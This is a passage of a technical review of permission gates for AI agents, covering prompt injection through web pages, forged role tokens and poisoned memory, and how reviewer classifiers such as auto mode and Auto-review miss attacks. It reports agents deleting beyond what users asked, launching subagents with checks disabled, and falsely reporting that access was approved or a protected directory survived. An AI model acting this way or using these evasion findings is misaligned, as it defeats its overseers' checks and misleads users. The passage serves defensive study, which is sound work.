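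Suppose the orchestrator reads "clear out the old build folders", guesses that this means `/srv/builds`, and tells a subagent to delete that directory. The user never named a path, but the orchestrator's instruction appears in the subagent's conversation as a user message that does. A gate that compares the proposed call with that message will find an exact match, and the deletion will seem better authorized the more specific the orchestrator's guess is.

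Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions in place of the user, therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while the reviewer can still recognize it as the orchestrator's own choice and reject it. A second check covers the subagent's full history when it finishes, since something the subagent read might have hijacked it. This check only attaches a warning to the results and cannot undo a deletion, but the reviewer also screens the subagent's actions as it works.

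These checks don't protect subagents that bypass them, and Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with permission checks disabled.

An orchestrator can also mistake a subagent's report for an outside fact, because the report is another model's opinion but typically arrives as a tool result, as a file listing or test result would. Before publishing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the alignment section against internal records. The review noted internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 could pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and plans to study such settings.

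### A consent click from a browser agent

When an outside application requests access to someone's account, the service usually shows a consent page and asks the account holder to press a button. The service treats a click from a signed-in browser as the account holder's decision, but that inference fails if an agent is operating the browser.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a web page. A two-sentence note planted on the page presented an access approval as part of the workflow and linked to the consent page. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete pending setup tasks, and the page, not the user, supplied the address for a webhook, a standing instruction to send an account's events to another server.

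| Condition | Runs in which the unauthorized action completed |
|---|---|
| Harmless note | 0 of 92 |
| Planted note, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Planted note, written policy in the agent's prompt | 7 of 10 |
| Planted note, check by the service | 0 of 70 |

Hossen tested the written policy on Haiku in the consent scenario. The policy said that only the user's task, not page text, could authorize an approval. Another version of the pages labelled the parties in its markup and addresses and used standard consent vocabulary. On those pages, only 1 attack in 10 succeeded under the same policy. A developer who tested only on them would have greatly overestimated the policy's effectiveness.

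Before the agent opens any page, the successful defence gives the service a list of the approvals that the user's task authorizes, specifying the application and account or the exact webhook address. The service rejects everything else, regardless of the model's judgment. The agents were misled just as easily as before and sent 103 unauthorized requests in the 70 defended runs, but the service refused them all. The service also completed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named that action.

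In a further test, the user named one account and the page asked for access to another. Haiku approved the page's account in 5 of 5 runs, and the service rejected every attempt because the account did not match the one the user had named. The attempts would have succeeded if the list had named only the application. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and did not submit an approval in any of 8 runs.

Blocking the agent's click did not stop the planted request from reaching the user. In 49 of the 53 defended consent runs, the agent's final answer recommended approving the access as a next step. Two more answers falsely stated that the access had been approved. A user who followed the recommendation would supply a genuine click, which the service would have good reason to accept. Hossen therefore suggests that the service report its decision directly to the user rather than through the agent.

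The 73 out of 73 success rate comes from scenarios that each used one prominent, direct note, and it does not hold generally. A less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Haiku and in none with GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. Newer models may also resist better. In Anthropic's browser tests, which covered other attacks, planted instructions succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5, with extended thinking and without added safeguards. The defence was also tested under favourable conditions, because the test server always received a correct list. A real service would need a way to identify agent-driven sessions and a channel for the list that web pages could not influence.

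The same problem can affect a host's own approval dialog. A click is an external signal only if the agent cannot press the button. If the agent controls the whole desktop and the dialog appears on it, the click may be model output.

### Claims relayed between agents

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues study what happens when one agent passes a claim to another that can act on it. In their example of a $100 expense, an agent may be able to send the message "the expense is approved" without having the right to approve it. The agent that receives the message may be able to request a payment without being able to make the payment system accept the request.

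The experiments used pairs of tasks in which the agent saw the same message but the hidden record differed. The expense had been approved in only one task of each pair. The agent could not tell the two apart, so the comparison measured how far it relied on the claim.

In one experiment, researchers replaced an unsigned claim with a signed one that carried authenticated, delegated authority. When the claim was false, this made Claude Sonnet 5 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 33 to 38 points more likely. The increases were about as large when the claim was true, so the signature made the models more willing to act but no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Because the signature combined proof of identity with proof of authority, the experiment cannot show which caused the increases. In a separate test, stating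 only the source's identity made Nemotron less willing to act, but did not make Claude or Llama 4 Maverick less willing.

A message's route made little difference when its wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons between routes met the study's threshold for a large effect. Results varied much more when agents could rewrite the message. Under one approval rule, switching routes reduced wrongly executed actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 but increased them by 6.7 points for Llama. The rewriting experiments changed the route and the wording together, so they do not show how much harm paraphrasing does on its own.

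The agents also received invalid proofs of approval. Nemotron requested the action anyway in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The payment tool completed none of these requests, because it verified the signatures itself and checked that they covered the requested action. A low rate of completed harm is therefore weak evidence that an agent behaves well, since a tool that checks properly can prevent harm even when the agent behaves badly.

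Such a tool cannot detect a false statement with valid signatures. Zhu and colleagues define an action's authority cut as the smallest number of signers who can approve it:

κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|, taken over every set *Q* of signers who may jointly approve action *x*.

The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof for a false claim, assuming that nobody shares or forges keys and the honest signers do not endorse unsupported claims. It is 1 if a single signature is enough and 2 if the rule requires any two of three managers. In a test with Llama on synthetic tasks, none of the false claims led to a completed action when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the cut, and all of them did when the number equalled the cut. This confirms how the mechanism works but does not estimate how models in general would behave, because Llama was the only model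 to pass the pilot checks, and those checks partly tested for the expected behaviour.

A tool that required the owner's signature on the exact deletion would stop an agent that had only heard that the owner approved from deleting the build folders.

### How text arrived and who wrote it

A slot records only how something arrived. The user role shows where the host put a message, and a session cookie shows which browser sent a request. Both records can be accurate even when a model wrote the message or pressed the button.

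In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the subagent receives a statement from *O* | *U* (the orchestrator quoting the user), but its conversation attributes the statement to *U* alone. If the host kept the orchestrator in the record, the gate would check the user's original message, which doesn't mention a path.

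## Verdicts from a separate model

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97% in August. Prompts that people almost always accept slow the work without checking much, so several companies now have a second model review proposed calls. Although its verdict is still a model-generated signal, the second model is a better judge than an acting model that labels its own action, because it did not propose the call and has no task to finish.

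Adding a reviewer model satisfies the tighten-only rule if the user had switched off every dialog, because the reviewer can only stop calls that would otherwise have run. It breaks the rule if the user had been reading each dialog carefully, because it releases calls that used to wait for a person. In March, Anthropic said that its reviewer, called auto mode, was meant for users who had switched off the dialogs. In August it made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans, so the comparison with careful reading now matters too.

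### How auto mode decides

Claude Code takes each proposed call through a fixed order and stops at the first step that settles it:

1. The host applies the user's permission rules and a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything. It first sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one covering every `python` command.
2. The host allows file edits inside the project directory, because the user can review them through version control.
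3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the call. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the disk. In the first stage, the classifier answers with a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If that answer is "block", the classifier reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The call stops only if the second answer is also "block".

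The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage stopped, and it can release them. When the classifier blocks a call, the acting model receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the host goes back to asking the user.

The classifier is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent lists the branches on the remote server and deletes those that match a pattern. The classifier should block the deletion because the user may have meant only local branches. By the same reasoning, it should block the call to delete `/srv/builds`, since that request was also vague and the model picked the target.

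### What the classifier is shown

The host removes the acting model's prose and tool results from a session before the classifier reads it. In the March design, this left only the user's messages and the tool calls.

Anthropic removes the acting model's prose so that justifications in it, such as a claim that the user has already approved the action, cannot influence the classifier. It removes tool results to keep the classifier from reading instructions planted in web pages and files. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

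Anthropic concedes that stripping has a drawback. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. In the build-folder example, the classifier would see the path `/srv/builds` but not the directory listing that led the model to choose it, so it could not distinguish a careful choice from a guess.

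Stripping also does not remove claims inside the call. Anthropic keeps the part of the call that runs, and `approved=true` is an argument of `delete_dir`, so it would presumably reach the classifier along with the path. A developer who defines such a tool should have the host delete that argument before the review.

The scheme also depends on correct role labels. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, tested auto mode by using the system prompt to instruct the agent to propose particular calls. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call. This is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but if the host has labelled model text as the user's, as Cursor's bugs made possible, the classifier will treat the model's words as the user's consent.

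According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier now also reads `CLAUDE.md`, the project's file of standing instructions. Anyone who can change that file can therefore influence the verdict. Before a command that might discard uncommitted work, the host itself runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether any such work exists. This restores some context without passing on text from a web page.

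### The March 2026 results

Anthropic measured the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% corresponds to 9 of 52 actions. (No whole number out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs.) A 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from 9% to 30%, but it accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also find harder to catch.

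Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. The proportion is invented, but it shows how the two kinds of error compare:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9,990 × 0.085 ≈ 849 | 10 × 0.066 ≈ 0.7 |
| Both stages | 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 | 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 |

The reasoning stage prevents about 809 needless blocks and lets through one more dangerous call. Given the interval above, the full pipeline would allow between 0.9 and 3 of the 10 dangerous calls. About 8 of its roughly 48 blocks would be justified. A needless block usually makes the agent retry once, whereas a missed dangerous call may delete a directory, so whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the agent can destroy.

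### Consent that does not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger of a deletion or force-push (which overwrites a branch's history on the server) but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which does not mention force-pushing. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence".

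As the acting model, Opus 5 made the same mistake when it read an earlier request too broadly and deleted 120 jobs. A reviewer that reads requests just as broadly will approve what the acting model proposes. This mistake is especially easy to make with a request like "Clear out the old build folders", because the user did ask for a deletion.

Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its documentation now tells users that an approval must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing approval. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the ban. However, it finds the ban by rereading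 the conversation, so the ban is lost if a summary omits that sentence. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for any prohibition that must hold.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues give the reviewer one narrow question to answer, without the acting model's pressure to finish the task. Keeping that question in its own model call also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve.

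OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's. According to *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, it typically receives the user's messages, the acting model's visible updates, tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but no hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out where "job abc123" came from. But the acting model's prose and any text planted in a tool result can also reach it. For Mistral's coding agent, *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes a design closer to Anthropic's, in which a model judges each call from the user's request and the tool's arguments.

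Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of internal requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of convenience. The remaining 0.9% approximates the rate of needless refusals if the users were right to approve, but the article gives reason to doubt that they were.

OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, a miss rate of 9.7%, compared with 17% for Anthropic's auto mode. The two rates are not directly comparable because OpenAI generated its cases while Anthropic collected real ones, and a generated case may be more plainly wrong than anything an agent does while trying to help. OpenAI's reviewer also refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories (running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data). When destructive deletions and data tampering are included, the refusal rate falls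 to 90.2%, which is the relevant figure for a tool like `delete_dir`, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra misses too minor to matter.

Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer in OpenAI's Auto-review into approving commands that the user had not approved, and OpenAI does not expect such a system to give firm guarantees. Auto-review also does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. Auto-review must also judge consent, since OpenAI lets it approve high-risk actions when the user's authorization is sufficient.

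### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic published several comparisons when it made auto mode the default. For the largest, which it ran itself, it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

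The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the other cells follow:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

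This is strong evidence that a tired person clicking through prompts is a poor safeguard. It is weaker evidence about people with something to lose, because the testers were not working on their own code. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode is known to be weak on commands that the user only partly asked for. Anthropic does not report the rate of needless blocks in these sessions.

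A second comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose their mode based on the work they are doing, so the mode may not have caused the difference.

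Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, gave Anthropic some of the successful ones and withheld the rest. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures come from Anthropic. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives none, but its list of problems that developers of such systems have to work out includes what a user's authorization means and how much a monitor should see.

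Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a comparison with Codex. The comparison used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times.

| Agent | With its reviewer | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The right-hand column affects how to interpret the left, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without any reviewer, so auto mode had very few left to stop. Auto-review, by contrast, cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. The comparison favours Claude Code as a whole, but it is weak evidence of which company has the better reviewer.

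Anthropic notes in a footnote that the test used Codex version 0.144.5 and that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, which could change the results. Trajectory Labs also replaced both companies' browser tools, which have built-in safeguards, with a common one. Zero successes in 720 attempts would ordinarily put the true success rate below about 0.4%, but these were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the test does not cover an attacker who studies auto mode and adapts.

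Such an attacker appeared within weeks. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it gets harmful code past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode also blocked the agent's own attempt to stop that code.

### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

The worst figures come from a test of vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because 36.8% of all state-changing actions never reached the classifier. When the expected command was missing, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Among the 160 actions the classifier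 judged, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of three products. They then added a sentence to each request naming the environment, owner and component the agent could act on, and had each reviewer judge the recorded actions again.

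| Product | Missed while the agent worked | Missed on review, original request | Missed on review, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The first two columns for Claude Code concern the same 24 actions. The classifier missed 13 of them during the original runs, 16 on review, and 10 on another pass over the same requests, so a single verdict on a borderline call depends partly on chance.

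Without the added sentence, none of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that forbade them appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so the reviewers had no way to detect that these targets were off limits. Nobody had said the targets were allowed, though, which is grounds for blocking under Anthropic's own instructions. Applied strictly, that principle would also have stopped many permitted actions, because the agent had worked out those targets for itself too. Once the requests stated the limits, the reviewers let through fewer out-of-scope actions, and false blocks fell to 2% or 3%.

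The sentence helped the acting models even more. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. If the user had asked the model to delete build folders under `/srv/builds` that no release still uses, the model might well have proposed a different call, and the reviewer would have had a stated limit to compare it with.

Yang and colleagues also measured the "job abc123" problem by having nine models review the recorded actions under one common procedure. When the models were told the limits but not shown the tool outputs, they missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, because the command contained only an identifier and the owner's name was in an earlier query result. They missed 4% when the outputs were included. None of the inputs contained planted text, so the comparison shows how many more of these cancellations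 are missed when outputs are stripped, but not how well stripping protects against planted text.

Codex's reviewer, which rates both the user's authorization and the risk, also approved some actions despite rating their authorization as low. With the limits stated, it rated authorization as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, but still approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually with a remark that the action was reversible or small. A host could prevent this with a fixed rule that blocks any action rated low on authorization.

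### Whether a related model counts as independent

In the November tests, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed GPT-5.5, and Qwen 3.7 Max reviewed its own calls. Mistral's agent can also fall back on the session's own model as reviewer. These pairings risk the same common-cause failure as self-assigned risk labels. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) notes that two checks that fail on the same cases miss nearly as much together as either does alone.

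Different models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models chose the same wrong answer substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. A better reviewer therefore makes fewer mistakes, but the acting model may make a larger share of the same ones.

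Using a stronger model as the reviewer has given mixed results. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at judging both risk and the user's intent. When Yang and colleagues substituted a stronger model from the same vendor, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. Misses fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

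Choosing a reviewer from another model family seems to help somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same factual claims, and mixing families reduced the correlation between their errors but did not remove their shared blind spot. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors, and even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed one another's code. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. None could distinguish correct code from wrong code well enough to serve as the check. These studies tested factual claims, grading and code rather than permissions, so they support the general pattern better than any particular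 error rate for a gate.

Even a person and a model can make overlapping errors. In Anthropic's study, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the testers and auto mode, compared with about 100 expected if their errors had been independent. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, presumably because some commands were less obviously alarming. Adding the testers' answers to auto mode's verdicts would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

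What the reviewing model reads may matter as much as who trained it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats a separate context and a different model as distinct remedies, and leaves open whether a separate context is enough on its own. A second agent that reads the first one's explanation can inherit its misunderstanding, which is another reason to remove that explanation from what the reviewer sees. A September 2026 experiment, cited in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), compared using different models with using independent sources of evidence, across 2,880 scenarios and with the same number of model calls. The approval rate for risky proposals was 62.9% when different models voted on the same evidence and 22.9% with independent sources of evidence.

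By this standard, a reviewer from the acting model's family with stripped input is only partly independent. It has not read the acting model's arguments, and it is judging a call it did not write, which made models less lenient in Khullar and colleagues' coding tests. But it has had much the same training, so if the acting model took the user's vague phrase "the old build folders" to mean everything in `/srv/builds`, the reviewer may well do the same. A model from another company might read the phrase differently, but it could not tell from the user's one sentence which builds customers are still running.

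## Whether a model can tell where a statement came from

Anthropic hides tool results from auto mode's classifier because text planted in them might influence its decision. This would be less necessary if models could reliably distinguish a user's request from a sentence in a file. The host labels every message with a role, which gives models some evidence of its source. If models ignore those labels, an acting model may propose calls that somebody other than the user asked for, and a reviewing model may approve them.

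### Role markers

In a chat template (a message format such as OpenAI's harmony), the role markers are usually reserved tokens, while ordinary text reaches the model as subwords (short words and pieces of longer ones). Every token has its own vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The marker that opens a user's turn looks like a short string of letters and punctuation in a log file, but the model can receive it as a single token. In the later stages of training, that token appeared only where one message really ended and another began.

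If somebody types the characters of a role marker into a file, the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens, may encode them as ordinary subwords or as the reserved token, which the model can't distinguish from a real role marker. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) put forged markers in a simulated tool result, encoded the same text both ways, and counted how often a model followed the planted instruction to call a tool. In one set of attacks, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 98% of cases with reserved tokens and 40% with subwords.

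The drop was between 39 and 66 percentage points in three of the four model families. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, it was at most 8 points, because the model could work out from the characters that a new turn was supposed to have begun. Suppressing its reasoning increased the drop to 50 points.

A host can block many forgeries by preventing outside text from becoming reserved tokens. A common tokenizer setting does this, but only for tokens declared special in the model's configuration. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, the setting missed the markers that delimit tool calls and tool results. Even where the setting worked, an attacker who searched for substitute markers came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the original success rate.

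### Training a model to rank its sources

Markers only separate messages. Instruction-hierarchy training aims to make the model keep to the ranking of roles, from system down to tool, when messages conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's rule formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *Cᵢ* the set that the *i*-th role's instructions allow. Working down from the system message,

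*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if that leaves any response, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ if it does not.

A lower role can add restrictions but cannot permit what a higher role has forbidden. If the system message forbids deleting anything under `/srv`, nothing in a file should make the deletion acceptable.

Each training task contains a high-priority instruction that a short program can check, such as a requirement to use a certain word, and a gap for a lower-priority message. A second model fills the gap by trying messages until it finds one likely to make the trained model break the instruction. The trained model receives a reward only if its response passes the program's check. Some tasks look forbidden but are allowed, so the model can't maximize its reward by refusing everything.

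After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score for following the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks. Its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks as they went. The model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat quality.

However, the rule settles conflicts, and the build-folder example may not contain one. The user asked the agent to delete old folders, and a planted line stating that everything in `/srv/builds` is old and approved for removal is consistent with that request. Taken literally, the rule allows the agent to act on the line, because deleting the whole directory is one way of doing what the user asked.

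Whether a piece of text is an instruction is not always obvious, because it can depend on the conversation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is plain data in one conversation but in another amounts to a request for project details, which the system prompt prohibits sharing.

### Text that sounds like the user

A model could resist a planted command because it perceives that the command came from a web page, or because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. Only the first would protect it against unfamiliar wording. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built a measuring tool, the role probe, to find out which it is:

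1. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's reply.
2. They ran the passages through a model and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token.
3. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict the role from the activations. The wording was the same in every role, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.
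4. They applied the classifier to new text. The probability it gives to the user role is the token's "Userness":

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *hₜ*), where *hₜ* is the activation at token *t*.

The researchers then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and put them under tool tags. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four open-weight models they tested, when it should have fallen to about zero if the tags determined which role the models perceived. The corresponding score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. Wording that sounds like a user apparently produces much the same internal pattern as a user tag.

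To connect this with behaviour, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarize web pages that contained a command to send a secret file to an outside server. The same command appeared in 212 templates. Some declared that the text came from the user, while others named another role or changed the formatting. The researchers measured the Userness of the command alone, excluding the template. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness, so a false statement about the source was enough to change how the model represented the same command.

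The correlation does not prove that misperception causes the failure, because a template might raise Userness and obedience independently. The correlation did hold among templates that presented their text as the user's, and after the researchers controlled for the claimed role. Better evidence of a cause comes from another of their experiments, in which they planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then reworded it to remove the imitation while keeping the argument. The planted text's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish roles better.

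### What a probe can and cannot show

In Leong's *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), probes in four open-weight models relied on formatting to identify whether text was labelled as system, user, retrieved or memory content. Their accuracy was 97.5% to 100%, compared with 25% for guessing, but it fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters. These figures come from the paper's October version, which withdraws headline claims made in the August version.

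The two studies are compatible. Ye and colleagues tested cases where the tag and the wording conflicted, and the wording had the stronger effect. Leong's main test did not include such conflicts, so it shows that a trace of the label is present in the activations but not that the model uses it.

Leong also tried to test whether models represent source more abstractly, by holding position, quotation and the instruction itself constant or balancing them across sources. The probes separated two phrasings of the same attribution as easily as they separated two sources, and a check on the model's first layer triggered a stopping rule that Leong had set in advance. The test therefore leaves open whether models have this more abstract representation.

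In a further experiment, called steering, Leong added the "source" direction found by the probes to models' activations to see whether their behaviour would change. Leong found no change in 1,895 trials across seven models. The scoring weakens this evidence because it recorded only whether the tool's name appeared in the output. A model that switched from deleting files to refusing would have counted as unchanged if it still named the tool. For five of the models, Leong also had no successful control to show that steering could change anything.

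The August version reported that GPT-4.1-mini recognized a forged claim of authority in nearly every trial and deleted the files anyway. The recognition score came from a keyword search that mostly matched sentences saying there was no sign of forgery. When Leong repeated the experiment, two judging models agreed that none of the 150 responses called the claim fabricated. In a larger rerun with ten models, the models stated doubt in only 25 of 509 deletions. Models therefore usually fail because they accept the claim as plausible, and a gate cannot detect this by searching their reasoning for suspicion.

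### One set of trials, three deletion rates

Leong's main behavioural experiment gave an agent two records in its memory. One protected a project directory, and the other was a fabricated notice, in one of 50 wordings, that ordered a cleanup. Leong ran it on 29 models and obtained 14,294 valid trials, all with simulated deletions. The share of unsafe trials depends heavily on which calls count:

| Calls that count as unsafe | Trials | Average across models |
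|---|---|---|
| A deletion whose path includes the protected directory's own path | 164 | 1.21% |
| Also a deletion of a directory that contains it | 1,823 | 12.9% |
| Any deletion | 2,851 | 20.2% |

The rates differ because none of the 50 notices named a directory, so the model had to choose one. It usually chose the parent, `/workspace`, instead of the protected `/workspace/project`. The narrowest rule, which Leong fixed before collecting the data, counts that choice as safe, although a recursive deletion on a real disk would also have deleted the protected directory. The middle rule counts it as unsafe. It also treats an empty path as the whole workspace, which accounts for 1.7 of its 12.9 points. The broadest rule adds 1,028 calls aimed elsewhere, such as at a temporary directory, where a deletion might do no harm.

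The middle rate is closest to what the owner of the files would care about, but Leong chose the rule that produces it after seeing the data. Without a fabricated notice, the rate was below 1% under all three rules.

A developer testing the build-folder agent could easily make the same mistake. A test that flags calls naming the current release's folder would not flag `delete_dir(path="/srv/builds")`, which deletes that folder along with the rest. The developer might not learn of the error from the model's account either. In 62% of the parent-directory calls that both judging models assessed, the agent reported a deletion but stated or implied that the protected directory had survived.

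### What the system prompt permits

All of those trials used a permissive system prompt, which told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. Leong also tested 15 models on 50 newly generated notices with a restrictive prompt, which gave read-only access and explicitly banned deletion. The models called the delete tool in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%). GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of those calls, and twelve models made none.

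The notices had changed along with the ban, so the ban alone may not explain the result. A smaller experiment on five models varied the prompt and the notices separately. With one fixed notice, the restrictive prompt reduced the deletion rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 96% to 40.5%. With new notices, o4-mini deleted nothing under either prompt, so the wording of the notice mattered more than the ban. Three of the other models deleted too rarely to show an effect.

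An attack success rate of zero may also have nothing to do with security. With one arrangement of the messages, Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted every attack but carried out none of the 50 deletions it was authorized to make.

Another of Leong's tests used a signal similar to `approved=true`. A user asked for a deletion that the system prompt did not allow, and only the memory record varied. When the record claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, models made the deletion call in 53 of 150 trials. They never made it when the record instead gave an equally long practical reason for the deletion, or when there was no record. GPT-4.1-mini, the oldest of the three models, made the call in all 50 of its trials with the permission claim, while GPT-5.1 made it in three and GPT-5.5 in none.

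### Changing only the source

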